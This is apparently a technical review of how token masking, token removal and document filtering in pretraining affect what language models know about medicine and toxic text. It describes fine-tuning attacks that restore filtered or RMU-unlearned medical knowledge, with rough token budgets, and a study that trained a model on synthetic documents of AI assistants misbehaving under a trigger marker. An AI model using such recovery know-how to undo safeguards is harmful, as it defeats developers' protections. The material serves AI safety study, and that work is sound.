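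Models trained with medical text filtered out recognised medicine almost as well as the unfiltered baseline. Small models trained with token filtering lagged behind, but the gap closed as model size increased. By contrast, a model that had read little toxic text was the worst at recognising toxicity.

Rathi and Radford say only that the models in these probes were trained with "token filtering", which covers both masking and removal. Their text gives no separate number for masked models, so we can't tell from it whether seeing medical words in context improved recognition.

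They next tested whether models with 61 million parameters could make a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, a medical preprint site. All the models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text. But the token-filtered models were substantially worse than the baseline, and apparently worse than the document-filtered models, at telling the two subjects apart.

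This is somewhat surprising, because the researchers left epidemiology and public health out of their definition of medicine. The token-filtered models should therefore have learned words such as "outbreak" and "transmission", which are common in work on infectious disease, more or less normally. Perhaps the classifier flagged many of them anyway. Rathi and Radford also report the subject test only for the 61-million-parameter models, the smallest in their scaling comparisons. The medical versus non-medical gap closed with scale, and this one may too. If it does, a large token-filtered model would represent the structure of medicine better than the small models' results suggest.

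### Refusals as a test of recognition

Refusal training tests whether a model can act on the distinction that a probe finds, and here Rathi and Radford do report masking and removal separately. They took their largest models, already trained to chat, and trained them to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of commonly searched medical questions, in one sentence while answering ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as usual. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted refusals on questions held out from this training. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

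The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline. The masked model refused them slightly less often than the baseline. Neither became noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary instructions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions.

In another version of the experiment, the models learned to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence. Removal again did best by a wide margin, and masking matched the baseline, so the masked model's small deficit in the first version is probably not meaningful. A masked model seems about as easy to train to refuse as an ordinary one.

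**Seen and unseen words.** Rathi and Radford's explanation is also their reason for doubting that exposure is necessary. A model can learn to refuse anything that contains unfamiliar words. This also explains the neurology result, because two unfamiliar subjects look alike to a model that recognises them only as unfamiliar.

The novelty explanation fits the difference between removal and masking well. After removal, medical words in a question look new to the model, apart from those the classifier missed. After masking, the model has read these words many times, so they are no longer a strong signal. If novelty were the only way to learn the task, the masked model would refuse at random. Instead, it refused about as selectively as the baseline, which couldn't have used novelty because it had read and written medical text throughout. The baseline presumably refuses by recognising the subject.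 The masked model may do the same, which would mean that it learned something about medical words from context. It could also be using a weaker form of novelty, since its last layers may treat these words differently because it never had to predict them.

Novelty can't explain why the document-filtered model did worse than the baseline. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and the document filter removed 18%, so at least 59% of all documents contained some medical tokens and stayed in the training data. The document-filtered model had therefore seen many medical words, though fewer than the baseline, and their novelty gave it little help. A likelier reason for its worse result is that it had read too little medicine to recognise the subject reliably, but enough that the words were no longer strange.

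Another possible explanation is that models with less medical knowledge refuse more easily because they have no good answer to give instead, whereas refusal training has to overcome the baseline's habit of answering medical questions. But the masked model also answers medical questions badly, and it didn't refuse more than the baseline. This counts against the explanation, unless giving even bad answers is a strong habit.

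Alpaca could not properly test the novelty explanation, because its questions use common words that all the models know. A better control would be questions full of unfamiliar words that have nothing to do with medicine. A developer could hide the vocabulary of a second, harmless subject, such as sailing, during pretraining and then train the model to refuse only medical questions. If the model refuses to say what a halyard is, it has learned to refuse unfamiliar words rather than medical ones. This matters for safety because such a model will refuse harmless questions about anything new, and it may answer a dangerous question phrased in everyday words.

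### What a successful probe leaves open

Much of a probe's score can come from vocabulary. Even a model with random weights gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with insults without using anything the model learned in training. Rathi and Radford's probe had 2.05 million labelled tokens, enough to learn a long list of medical words one by one. Wang and colleagues fitted each probe on 8,000 comments, which gave it less opportunity to learn individual words. The contrast between toxic and medical text may therefore come partly from the size of the probes' training sets and partly from the task, since deciding whether a whole comment is toxic is harder than deciding whether "catheter" is a medical word.

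Vocabulary matters less when researchers compare models. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every model received the same comments, so every probe could have relied on a list of bad words. The masked model's lead over the low-risk baseline must therefore come from training. But the improvement could still be narrow. The masked model had read Reddit slang in its natural setting, and it may have learned which slang words are insults without learning to judge a comment in which every word is polite.

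A model can also recognise a subject without knowing much about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could identify medical tokens nearly as well as the baseline, but the largest of them scored around chance on medical licensing questions.

Testing on pairs of texts that use the same words would solve both problems. For medicine, the pair could be "aspirin raises the risk of bleeding" and "aspirin lowers the risk of bleeding", in a set where "raises" and "lowers" appear equally often in true and false statements. A probe can separate these only if the activations contain information about what aspirin does. For toxic text, the pair could be an insult aimed at a reader and a moderator's note that quotes the same insult. Researchers could run the test, with the same probe and layers each time, on the unfiltered baseline, the masked model, the model trained with token removal, and a model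 with random weights. The random model's score shows how much is due to vocabulary alone. If the masked model scores higher than the one trained with removal, the knowledge came from reading the flagged words. If the two score about the same, seeing those words taught the model little that the probe can find.

To find out whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found, researchers have to change the model's activations along it. Li and colleagues did this while their models were writing, using a method called inference-time intervention. They shifted the activations of the 30 attention heads whose probes were most accurate, at three strengths. Without the shift, models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. With it, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, up to a point, and then climbed again. The directions therefore affect what these models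 write, and shifting along them controlled toxicity better in models trained on some toxic text. All of these models had been trained to produce toxic text as well as read it, and Wang and colleagues ran no comparable test on their masked models.

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to compare what more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models represent internally about toxicity with how toxic their outputs are. This comparison can show whether the two are correlated, but only an intervention can show that one causes the other.

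For a masked model, the gradient argument points to the harmless text after a masked passage as the place to look. Researchers could erase the probe's direction, which for a unit vector $\hat{w}$ means replacing each activation $h$ by

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w},$$

and measure the loss on harmless sentences that follow a masked passage. If the loss rises more than it does after erasing a random direction, the model was using the representation for reading. If it stays the same, either the model ignores that direction or it stores the same information in others as well, and erasing several directions in turn would help to tell these apart.

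## Generation and recall before further training

Researchers need to know how a masked model responds to ordinary prompts before they can claim it has a hidden capability. In every experiment so far, masked models have produced much less of the masked material than normally trained models, whether it was abuse, a name, an email signature or medicine. But some of the tests were much more demanding than others, and a model can do badly on several of them only because it hasn't learned to write certain words.

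### Toxic continuations

Wang and colleagues measured toxic writing with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings for a model to continue. They used 2,000 openings per model and greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Perspective API, an automatic service that rates comments, then scored each continuation from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

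The unfiltered baseline produced significantly more toxic continuations than any other model, and the control produced the least toxic ones. The masked and unlikelihood models came in between, and no baseline was better than them at both recognising and avoiding toxicity. As with the probe scores, the order of the models is clearer than how much they differ. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as better understanding without more toxic output, but since the control was the least toxic, masking may have made the output slightly more toxic.

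The smaller experiment with growing amounts of toxic Reddit text supports this reading. Toxic output rose much less in the masked models than in those trained normally on the same text, but it still rose, even though the toxic sentences never counted in the loss. One likely reason is that each added document also contains sentences that the classifier scored as harmless, some of which may be hostile in ways it missed. Another is that the masked text shifts hidden states that the model also uses to generate text. Training a model at each amount on only the harmless sentences from the same documents would help separate these two explanations.

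Masking whole sentences may also make a model more polite than it would be if it had never learned to write abuse. In a heated thread, some insults are followed by another insult and others by a harmless sentence. The mask removes the first case from the loss and keeps the second, so the model learns that harmless text follows abuse more often than it actually does. This affects how the model starts a new sentence, but not how it continues an insult it has already begun, which depends on what it learned from the rest of its training data.

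Greedy decoding is a weak test for rare behaviour. A model that would write an insult once in fifty samples can get the same score as one that never would, because the insult is never the most probable continuation. Kosireddy and Lucas avoided greedy decoding in their memorisation tests because earlier work had found that it misses much of what a model has memorised. Sampling many continuations of each opening and counting the worst ones would be a better test of a chatbot that millions of people use.

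Unlike masking, the unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity there was 17.91, compared with 17.41 for the unfiltered baseline and 17.14 for the masked model. All of them did equally well on ordinary web text. Penalising toxic words seems to have pushed the model away from Reddit's writing style in general.

### Facts attached to a masked name

Wang and colleagues also tested masking on facts, using TOFU, a data set of questions and answers about invented authors, whom the model can't have read about before. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone for three passes through the data, masking the authors' names wherever they appeared. They then asked the questions, counted the responses that contained any of the authors' first or last names, and had GPT-4o judge whether the facts were right. They trained each version three times.

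| Model | Gave a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names with unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The model in the first row had never been trained on text about these authors, yet it named them most often because it copied their names from the questions. The masked model mostly wrote "she" or "he" instead. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it answered that she is best known for writing chick lit.

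Masking reduced naming far below the level of the untrained model, which is more surprising because positions where a name comes next don't count in the loss. The reason is probably the same as for the toxic sentences. The first word of an answer counts in the loss only when it isn't a name, so the model learns to begin with something else. The model can still copy in general, but this fine-tuning taught it a narrow format in which a name is never the right next word.

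The mask covered only the name "Roshni Rahman", so facts about her, such as the genre "chick lit", counted in the loss every time they appeared. In training, the model read the name and then had to predict the genre, which taught it to use the name as a retrieval cue. The result is good evidence that a model can attach knowledge to a word it was never trained to write, but it is no evidence that the model can recall masked content, because the facts it recalled were not masked.

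For dangerous knowledge, the closest case to the TOFU experiment is a classifier that flags a pathogen's name but misses the sentences that describe it. A masked model could then answer questions about the pathogen without naming it. The experiment doesn't apply if the classifier also flags the descriptions. To test that case, researchers could mask the genres, leave the names as targets, and ask the model to pick each author's genre from four options. The model could answer with a single letter, without writing anything that had been masked. If it did better than chance, it must have inferred the genres from the surrounding text.

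The masked model gave fully correct answers less often than the normally trained model. Part of the gap may come from questions about who an author is, which a model that avoids names can't answer. The judging is also somewhat uncertain because the researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts against their own on only 15 responses.

### Text recalled word for word

Kosireddy and Lucas tested whether a model can recite a particular string, a narrower question than whether it knows a subject, which the medical experiments tested. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails whose invented signature contained a postal address, a phone number and an email address. They tried to extract the signature with two prompts, after one and after three passes through the data, and drew 100 samples each time with some randomness in the choice of words.

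| Prompt | Training | Normal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off and name (11 tokens of the signature) | Three passes | 100% | 0% |
| A single space | Three passes | 47% | 0% |
| Sign-off and name | One pass | 86% | 0% |
| A single space | One pass | 15% | 0% |

After three passes, the normal model had memorised the signature and wrote it out in almost half of its samples with no real prompt. The masked model wrote it in none of its 100 samples, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Only verbatim copies counted as recall, so a sample with the right phone number but the wrong street would have counted as a failure.

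The trigger phrase gave a weaker contrast because even the normal model rarely wrote it. After one pass, the phrase appeared in only 1% of the normal model's samples, so a zero from the masked model means little. The masked model's advantage in responding to the phrase also appeared after one pass, when it added the watermark notice in 33% of samples, against 14% for the normal model. Kosireddy and Lucas suspect that this advantage could come from their training settings or the small samples.

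They expect their results to hold for larger models because memorisation grows with model size. By that reasoning, a larger model trained normally should memorise the signature at least as well. But this doesn't show that a larger model trained with masking would still score zero, and it may also be better at working out a masked string from hints elsewhere in the data.

### How much medicine a filtered model has lost

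Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering out a whole subject, medicine, by comparing models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A raw loss on medical text is hard to interpret, so they converted it into loss-matched compute, the amount of calculation an unfiltered model would have used in training to reach the same medical loss as the filtered one. The slowdown is how many times more compute the filtered model used.

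Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have medical losses of 4.0, 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.2. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100-fold. When the filtered loss falls between the losses of two unfiltered models, Rathi and Radford interpolate linearly on log-log axes.

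For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The masked models had a higher medical loss than the document-filtered ones, so their slowdown was more than that of document filtering. Compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. By that rough calculation, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model of 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered one about as well as an ordinary model of 330 million.

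The slowdown also grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text falls more slowly with compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. If the unfiltered loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss is $bC^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then the slowdown at compute $C$ is

$$\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

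The second factor rises with $C$, so the filtered model falls further behind with each increase in size. The first factor makes the slowdowns so large. In the example above, $\alpha$ is about 0.1, so a loss only 25% higher means a tenfold slowdown. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore makes the difference in loss seem larger than it is.

Loss-matched compute also can't distinguish a model that lacks medical knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it in its predictions. Loss on medical text depends on how much probability the model gives to medical words, and masking is designed to stop the model from learning to predict those words. A masked model that understood a good deal of medicine would still have a high loss and therefore a large slowdown. Exams are a better test of what the model knows.

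### Medical exams

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on about 122,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and then tested them on medical ones. The fine-tuning taught the models the format, raising their accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%. But on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, all the filtered models still scored near chance, which is 25% with four options. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They lost a little accuracy in biology, which is close to medicine, and nothing noticeable in other subjects.

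This test is reasonably fair to a masked model. The model has to read the question and the options, which contain medical words it has often seen as context, but it only has to write one letter, never a masked word. If masked training had taught it much medicine that it couldn't put into words, some of that knowledge should have shown up here, but the model did not pass.

A second version used models without any fine-tuning and counted the answer text with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Unlike the first, this version handicaps masked models, because they have to give sensible probabilities to medical phrases. The filtered models again scored around chance. Since the two formats agree, an inability to write medical words can't be the whole explanation, and the masked models probably had little usable medical knowledge.

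This evidence is limited because even an unfiltered model of 1.8 billion parameters does poorly on medical questions, which leaves little room between a good score and chance. Fine-tuning on questions about other subjects may also fail to connect medical knowledge in the model's middle layers to its choice of answer letter.

### Answers in the models' own words

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models on 460,000 chat examples and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each response for correctness, relevance and fluency. A true statement counted as correct even if it didn't answer the question. Token filtering still cut the share of correct responses by up to 20 times, and the shares of relevant and fluent ones by about 3 times. Those multiples come from a chart caption, and the text of the paper's first version gives different ones, so the direction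 of the effect is more certain than its size. Document filtering lowered the shares less. On general questions from Alpaca, all the models did about equally well, although the researchers ran that check only once.

The question "How do adults usually get botulism?" shows the differences well:

| Treatment | The model's answer, in short |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered training | By eating food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* |
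| Document filtering | From food poisoning, with *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria* among the causes |
| Loss masking | From a combination of bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Token removal | Botulism is the formation of a larger, more complex cell after cell division |

The document-filtered model roughly identifies what kind of thing botulism is. The masked model writes fluent but unrelated sentences, although the word may have appeared in its training context many times. Both token-filtered models started discussing low temperatures when asked how to tell a cold from Covid.

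Another sample suggests that a model still learns something from masked text. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the unfiltered model described laser surgery and injections. The masked model talked about managing diabetes with diet and exercise. The model trained with token removal talked about therapy for overcoming symptoms, as if the question were about counselling. Rathi and Radford had left wellness and psychology out of their definition of medicine, so both filtered models had learned to write such text. Of the two, only the masked model connected "diabetic" to the right kind of advice. The gradient argument predicts this when harmless advice follows a masked word, but the classifier may also have missed "diabetic" often enough for the model to learn it normally. The paper prints answers to only five randomly chosen questions, too few to tell which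 explanation is right.

The filtered models could use medical words that were already in the question, but they almost always used them wrongly. One generated the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Copying a word from the prompt is a general skill that a model learns from all its training text, so a medical word in an answer is poor evidence of medical knowledge.

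### Starting the mask late

All these results depend on masking from the start of pretraining. Rathi and Radford also trained models of up to 521 million parameters in which they turned on masking at different points. Starting 40% of the way through made masking about ten times less effective, as measured by loss-matched compute.

Starting masking late makes it much less effective because the model learns to write medical words during the first 40% of training, and later masking doesn't reverse that. If the model forgot nothing, it would predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 40% of the compute, which is only a 2.5-fold slowdown at any model size. Some forgetting probably makes the actual slowdown larger.

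Errors in the labels have a similar effect. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered progressively less. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by masking far more text than it confidently flagged. In large enough models, this kept loss on medical text high while the models learned other subjects from the remaining text, although every model lost some general ability.

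Wang and colleagues added their masked text only in the last steps of pretraining, to a model that had read little toxic text before then. The same method would probably have a much weaker effect on a model pretrained on unfiltered web text.

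## How fast fine-tuning restores masked knowledge and style

A masked model that answers medical questions with nonsense may need only a little more training to answer them well, and an attacker who has the weights can do that training. Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine, comparing masking directly with token removal and document filtering. There is much less evidence on toxic style, and it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

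### Teaching the models medicine

To simulate an attacker, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on PubMed articles. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical text.

A model learns slowly if the learning rate is too low or too high, so a badly chosen rate can make a fragile model look robust in such a test. The researchers tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, each with two strengths of weight decay (a pull that keeps the weights small), and kept the setting that reached parity in the fewest steps. The best rate for the largest models was 0.0005, inside that range. At 224 million and 1.03 billion parameters it was 0.001, the highest they tried, so an even higher rate might have brought those models to parity sooner. They list one rate for each model size, not for each treatment.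 If all the models of one size shared a rate, it may have suited some treatments better than others.

Each step of this fine-tuning used 40,960 tokens. The researchers pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 36 billion tokens for the largest models. For those models, one fine-tuning step used about a millionth as much text as pretraining.

### RMU, the yardstick

For comparison, Rathi and Radford also attacked models that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning. They used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which they rate as close to the best available unlearning method. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget-domain text and tries to leave its activations on other text as they were. In outline, its loss is

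$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h$ gives the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, $h_0$ gives those of the original model, $x_f$ is forget-domain text and $x_r$ is retain-domain text. The vector $u$ points in a random direction that stays fixed throughout. The first term pulls the activations on every medical text towards the same meaningless point, and the second penalises any change on other text.

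Rathi and Radford set $c$ to 20 and $\alpha$ to 100. They used PubMed articles as the forget text and Project Gutenberg books as the retain text, and trained for 1,000 steps, well past when the loss on medical text began to level off. They applied the loss at the model's middle layer and changed only the feed-forward parts of that layer and the two before it. In the largest model, 29 of the 32 layers stayed the same.

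RMU appeared very effective before the attack. The treated model's loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. A loss of 10.73 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 46,000. This is only slightly better than guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a loss of 11.5.

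The RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This is probably because RMU had scrambled a few layers in the middle of the model and left the medical knowledge in the others. Fine-tuning only had to undo the scrambling, while the filtered models had to learn to write about medicine for the first time.

### Tokens needed to reach parity

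At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model reached parity first. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as many. The last two columns of the table illustrate these ratios by assuming that the RMU model needed 100 steps.

| Model | Tokens to parity (RMU = 1) | Steps, if RMU took 100 | Tokens in that case |
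|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then RMU | 1 | 100 | 4 million |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 150 | 6 million |
| Loss masking | 3 | 300 | 12 million |
| Token removal | 13 | 1,300 | 53 million |

Removal withstood fine-tuning about 4.3 times as long as masking did (13 / 3), and masking withstood it about twice as long as document filtering did (3 / 1.5). RMU cancels out of both divisions, so using a stronger unlearning method as the baseline would give the same results. Because the published ratios are rounded, the first figure could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.4, and the second from 1.6 to 2.4.

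A ratio also doesn't show whether an attack is practical. In the illustration, even the model trained with removal recovers after 53 million tokens, about 0.15% of the text used to pretrain it. An attacker who can find that many tokens of medical articles would hardly care whether recovery takes 300 steps or 1,300. But if a subject has little public text, the same ratio could determine whether the attack works at all.

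Some developers may want recovery to be easy. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and restore the missing subject in a second version for trusted users, without pretraining again. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. But both would be doing the same kind of training, so a treatment that slows the attacker also raises the developer's costs. Any advantage for the developer would have to come from its larger budget and better data.

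### What the masked models had learned

The masked models and the models trained with removal differed only in whether they received the real word or a hidden token at the flagged positions, so the 4.3-fold gap must come from that difference. The gap is the best evidence so far that seeing technical text only as context leaves something in the model that fine-tuning can use. Its direction is as expected from the gradient argument.

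Labelling mistakes may also have contributed. If the classifier flags "Clostridium" but misses "toxin" in the same sentence, both kinds of model learn to predict "toxin", but only the masked model learns to predict it after "Clostridium". A masked model may therefore recover quickly partly because it learned real medicine from the missed words, in sentences it could read in full. If so, the gap would be smaller with perfect labels.

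Researchers could measure this by repeating the attack on models with different amounts of labelling error. If the gap between masking and removal shrinks as the labels improve, the words the classifier missed help explain the gap. If it stays the same, reading the flagged words as context is enough to explain it. Rathi and Radford trained such models by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random, but they report only how much worse the filtering worked before any attack.

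### Whether the hidden token slows recovery

The gap could also exaggerate what the masked model knows, because token removal may handicap a model in a way that has little to do with medicine. During pretraining, a model trained with removal sees a hidden token in place of each medical word. The PubMed articles contain the real words, many of which it has hardly ever received as input. Their embeddings are close to random and may disturb its predictions of ordinary words nearby. Some of the extra fine-tuning could therefore go into learning to process these words as input, before the model makes much progress on medicine.

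The loss curves are weak evidence against this. Models should learn to handle unfamiliar words quickly, so we would expect the loss to fall steeply at first and then more slowly. Rathi and Radford describe a gradual, consistent fall for the filtered models. But they were contrasting these curves with RMU's sudden drop, and a modest early dip might not stand out next to it.

A direct test would be to train only the embeddings of the flagged words for roughly the first hundred steps of the attack, with every other weight frozen. If the removal model's loss falls most of the way to the masked model's, the removal model mainly lacked usable embeddings for those words. If the loss barely moves, the removal model is missing something deeper in the network, such as the connection between a disease and its symptoms.

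Researchers could also delete the flagged words instead of replacing them with a hidden token, so that the model sees neither the token nor the medical words. If this model recovers as slowly as the one trained with the hidden token, the token does not explain the slow recovery. However, the deletions leave ungrammatical sentences, which may make the model's English worse.

### Why document filtering held out for less time than masking

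The document-filtered model recovered about twice as fast as the masked model, even though the filter kept it from reading most medical text and masking let the other model read nearly all of it. This is probably because the filter still let a lot of medical text through, and the model learned to write that text in the ordinary way.

We can estimate how much medical text the filter let through from Rathi and Radford's counts. More than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37% of the pretraining documents, but the filter dropped only 18% of all documents. So at least 19% of the documents were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the data. If documents are about equally long, the medical text in these makes up at least 1.9% of all tokens. About half the tokens in the dropped documents were medical, so the filter removed medical text equal to about 9% of all tokens. On these rough figures,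 it let through at least a sixth of the medical text, or about 700 million tokens for the largest model.

The token classifier also let some medical text through. It disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so it probably missed about a tenth of the medical ones. The two filters may differ more in the kind of medical text they let through than in the amount. The token classifier probably misses scattered words on the edge of the subject, while the document filter passes whole paragraphs about things like a farmer's allergy or a footballer's knee operation. These paragraphs state medical facts in full, and the model is trained to predict every word. If this is right, learning to predict a fraction of the medical text prepared a model for recovery better than reading nearly all of it as context.

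The document-filtered model also had a lower medical loss than the masked model at the start of the attack, which could explain some of its lead. But starting loss doesn't reliably predict how fast a model recovers, since the RMU model started with by far the highest loss and recovered first.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making the document filter stricter until the document-filtered model starts with the same medical loss as the masked one, and then attacking both. The stricter filter would remove more good text, so they would also have to check that it hadn't made the model worse at learning in general. If the masked model then recovered faster, it would have kept something useful from the text it saw only as context that its starting loss didn't show.

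### Larger models

Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to reach parity. The share fell fastest for the RMU models, so the advantage of filtering over RMU grows with model size.

A falling share doesn't always mean that the attacker needs fewer tokens, because larger models also have more pretraining text. Suppose the share falls with pretraining compute $C$ as $C^{-\gamma}$. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the model's size, so the amount of text grows as the square root of compute. The number of fine-tuning tokens needed, $N$, then follows

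$$N \propto C^{\,1/2-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.3, a model with 100 times the compute needs about 25% of the share but 2.5 times as many tokens. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, it needs about 4% of the share and 40% as many tokens. These exponents are only examples, because the researchers plot the curves without stating their slopes.

This trend is compatible with the one from pretraining, where filtering set larger models back further on medical text. The largest model trained with removal predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model of 22 million parameters, but it should learn much faster than that small model would, because it already has a good command of English and knows a fair amount of biology. Filtering therefore leaves a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge, but the larger model is also better at filling that gap.

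Rathi and Radford give the recovery ratios only for the largest model size and don't say whether masking falls further behind removal as models grow. Extrapolating the 4.3-fold gap to a model a hundred times larger would be a guess. They also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, and call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

### Instruction tuning is a weaker test for toxic style

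No published study appears to have run the equivalent attack on a model trained with masked toxic text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on harmless examples of requests and good answers, which teach a model to behave like an assistant. They used 150,000 examples from Tulu V2, a public collection, because the full collection would have exceeded their computing budget. They went through the examples once, with the settings that OLMo's developers had used. Afterward, the masked models still recognized toxic text well and produced little of it.

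This result addresses one worry, that masking might leave a model prone to writing abuse, which any further training could trigger. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a chat model can damage its safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. Instruction tuning had no comparable effect on the masked models.

But most answers in such a collection are polite, so the training mainly made polite answers more likely. A masked model with a strong latent ability to write insults could have passed this test as easily as one without it.

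A proper recovery test would fine-tune the models on toxic comments and count the tokens each needs before it writes as much abuse as the unfiltered baseline. The low-risk baseline could stand in for token removal, since it had learned the same harmless Reddit sentences as the masked model without the toxic ones around them. If the masked model matched the unfiltered baseline after fewer tokens than the low-risk baseline did, reading the toxic sentences would have prepared it to write them.

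Researchers would need to choose the baseline carefully, because Wang and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on only 115 million tokens of possibly or clearly toxic text, at the very end of pretraining. A model might match it after so little fine-tuning that the test couldn't distinguish the treatments. Researchers could set a harder target by comparing against a model that had read unfiltered web text throughout pretraining. The fine-tuning should take much less time than the original training runs, which took at most 36 hours on up to four graphics processors.

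### A masked marker and risky advice

The closest experiment on harmful behaviour is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which masked a single invented token and found that the masked model was safer after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers added the token, which stands for a "quarantine" mode, to the vocabulary of the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on 600 million tokens. Half came from synthetic documents in which AI assistants behave badly in quarantine mode and normally outside it, and half came from the model's original pretraining data, to prevent forgetting. They set the loss to zero wherever the quarantine token came next, so the model learned what the token goes with but never learned to write it.

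They then trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the marker, followed by 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice. In one, a parent asks for a safe way to save for college fees, and the assistant recommends obscure cryptocurrencies. The instructions at the start of each risky-advice conversation contained the marker, so the model could link the bad advice to the quarantine mode. This last stage took about 60 steps, or roughly two million tokens.

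The main result concerns the documents about the quarantine mode, not the mask. Without the marker in its instructions, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not those documents. With the marker, the bad behaviour returned to about the level of the untreated model.

To test the mask, the researchers trained a second model the same way but also counted the loss on the marker. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, the two models behaved equally well. Afterwards, the masked model was "markedly safer" when its instructions didn't include the marker. It was also slightly more capable, and it picked up harmless writing styles from the fine-tuning data about as well as the unmasked model. The researchers say the reason is poorly understood.

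The unmasked model may have learned to predict the marker in ordinary text, and so to treat ordinary conversations as if the quarantine mode might be on. Masking would make this less likely. The researchers could check by measuring how much probability the unmasked model gives to the marker when nobody has mentioned it. They compared the masked and unmasked models only at 120 billion parameters. The method as a whole worked poorly at 30 billion and had mixed effects at 550 billion, so the benefit of masking could also change with model size.

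Unlike a harmful passage, a marker has no harmful content of its own. The risky answers in the synthetic documents counted in the loss, so the model learned to write them in the normal way, and fine-tuning only had to turn that behaviour on. In a masked toxic comment, the flagged words are the ones the developer doesn't want the model to write, and an attacker has to teach the model to produce them.

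The marker also has the same form in every document, so the model can learn a single, sharp association with it. Masking harmful passages affects thousands of words in thousands of contexts, and many of those words are ordinary training targets in other documents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that masking one token can change how later harmful training generalises, but little evidence on whether a model that has read masked abuse learns to write it faster in fine-tuning.

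### Why style may return sooner than knowledge

No published experiment appears to have compared how fast masked style and masked knowledge return, so any claim about which returns first is conjecture. Toxic style seems more likely to, because every toxic comment is an example of it. A thousand hostile comments on a thousand subjects produce gradients that point in much the same direction and add up. Medical facts are more separate, so training on a passage about asthma inhalers does little to teach a model about botulism. Suppose a model needs ten passages about a fact to learn it, and a subject consists of 1,000 such facts. The model then needs 10,000 passages to learn the subject, but it would need only 100 to learn a style, even if a style took ten times as many examples as a fact.

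Li and colleagues changed how toxic their 4chan models' text was by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads in fixed directions, without teaching the models any new words. A fixed shift might also make a model sound like a doctor, but it could not teach the model the right dose of a drug. If a small adjustment is enough to make a model abusive, fine-tuning should be able to do the same quickly.

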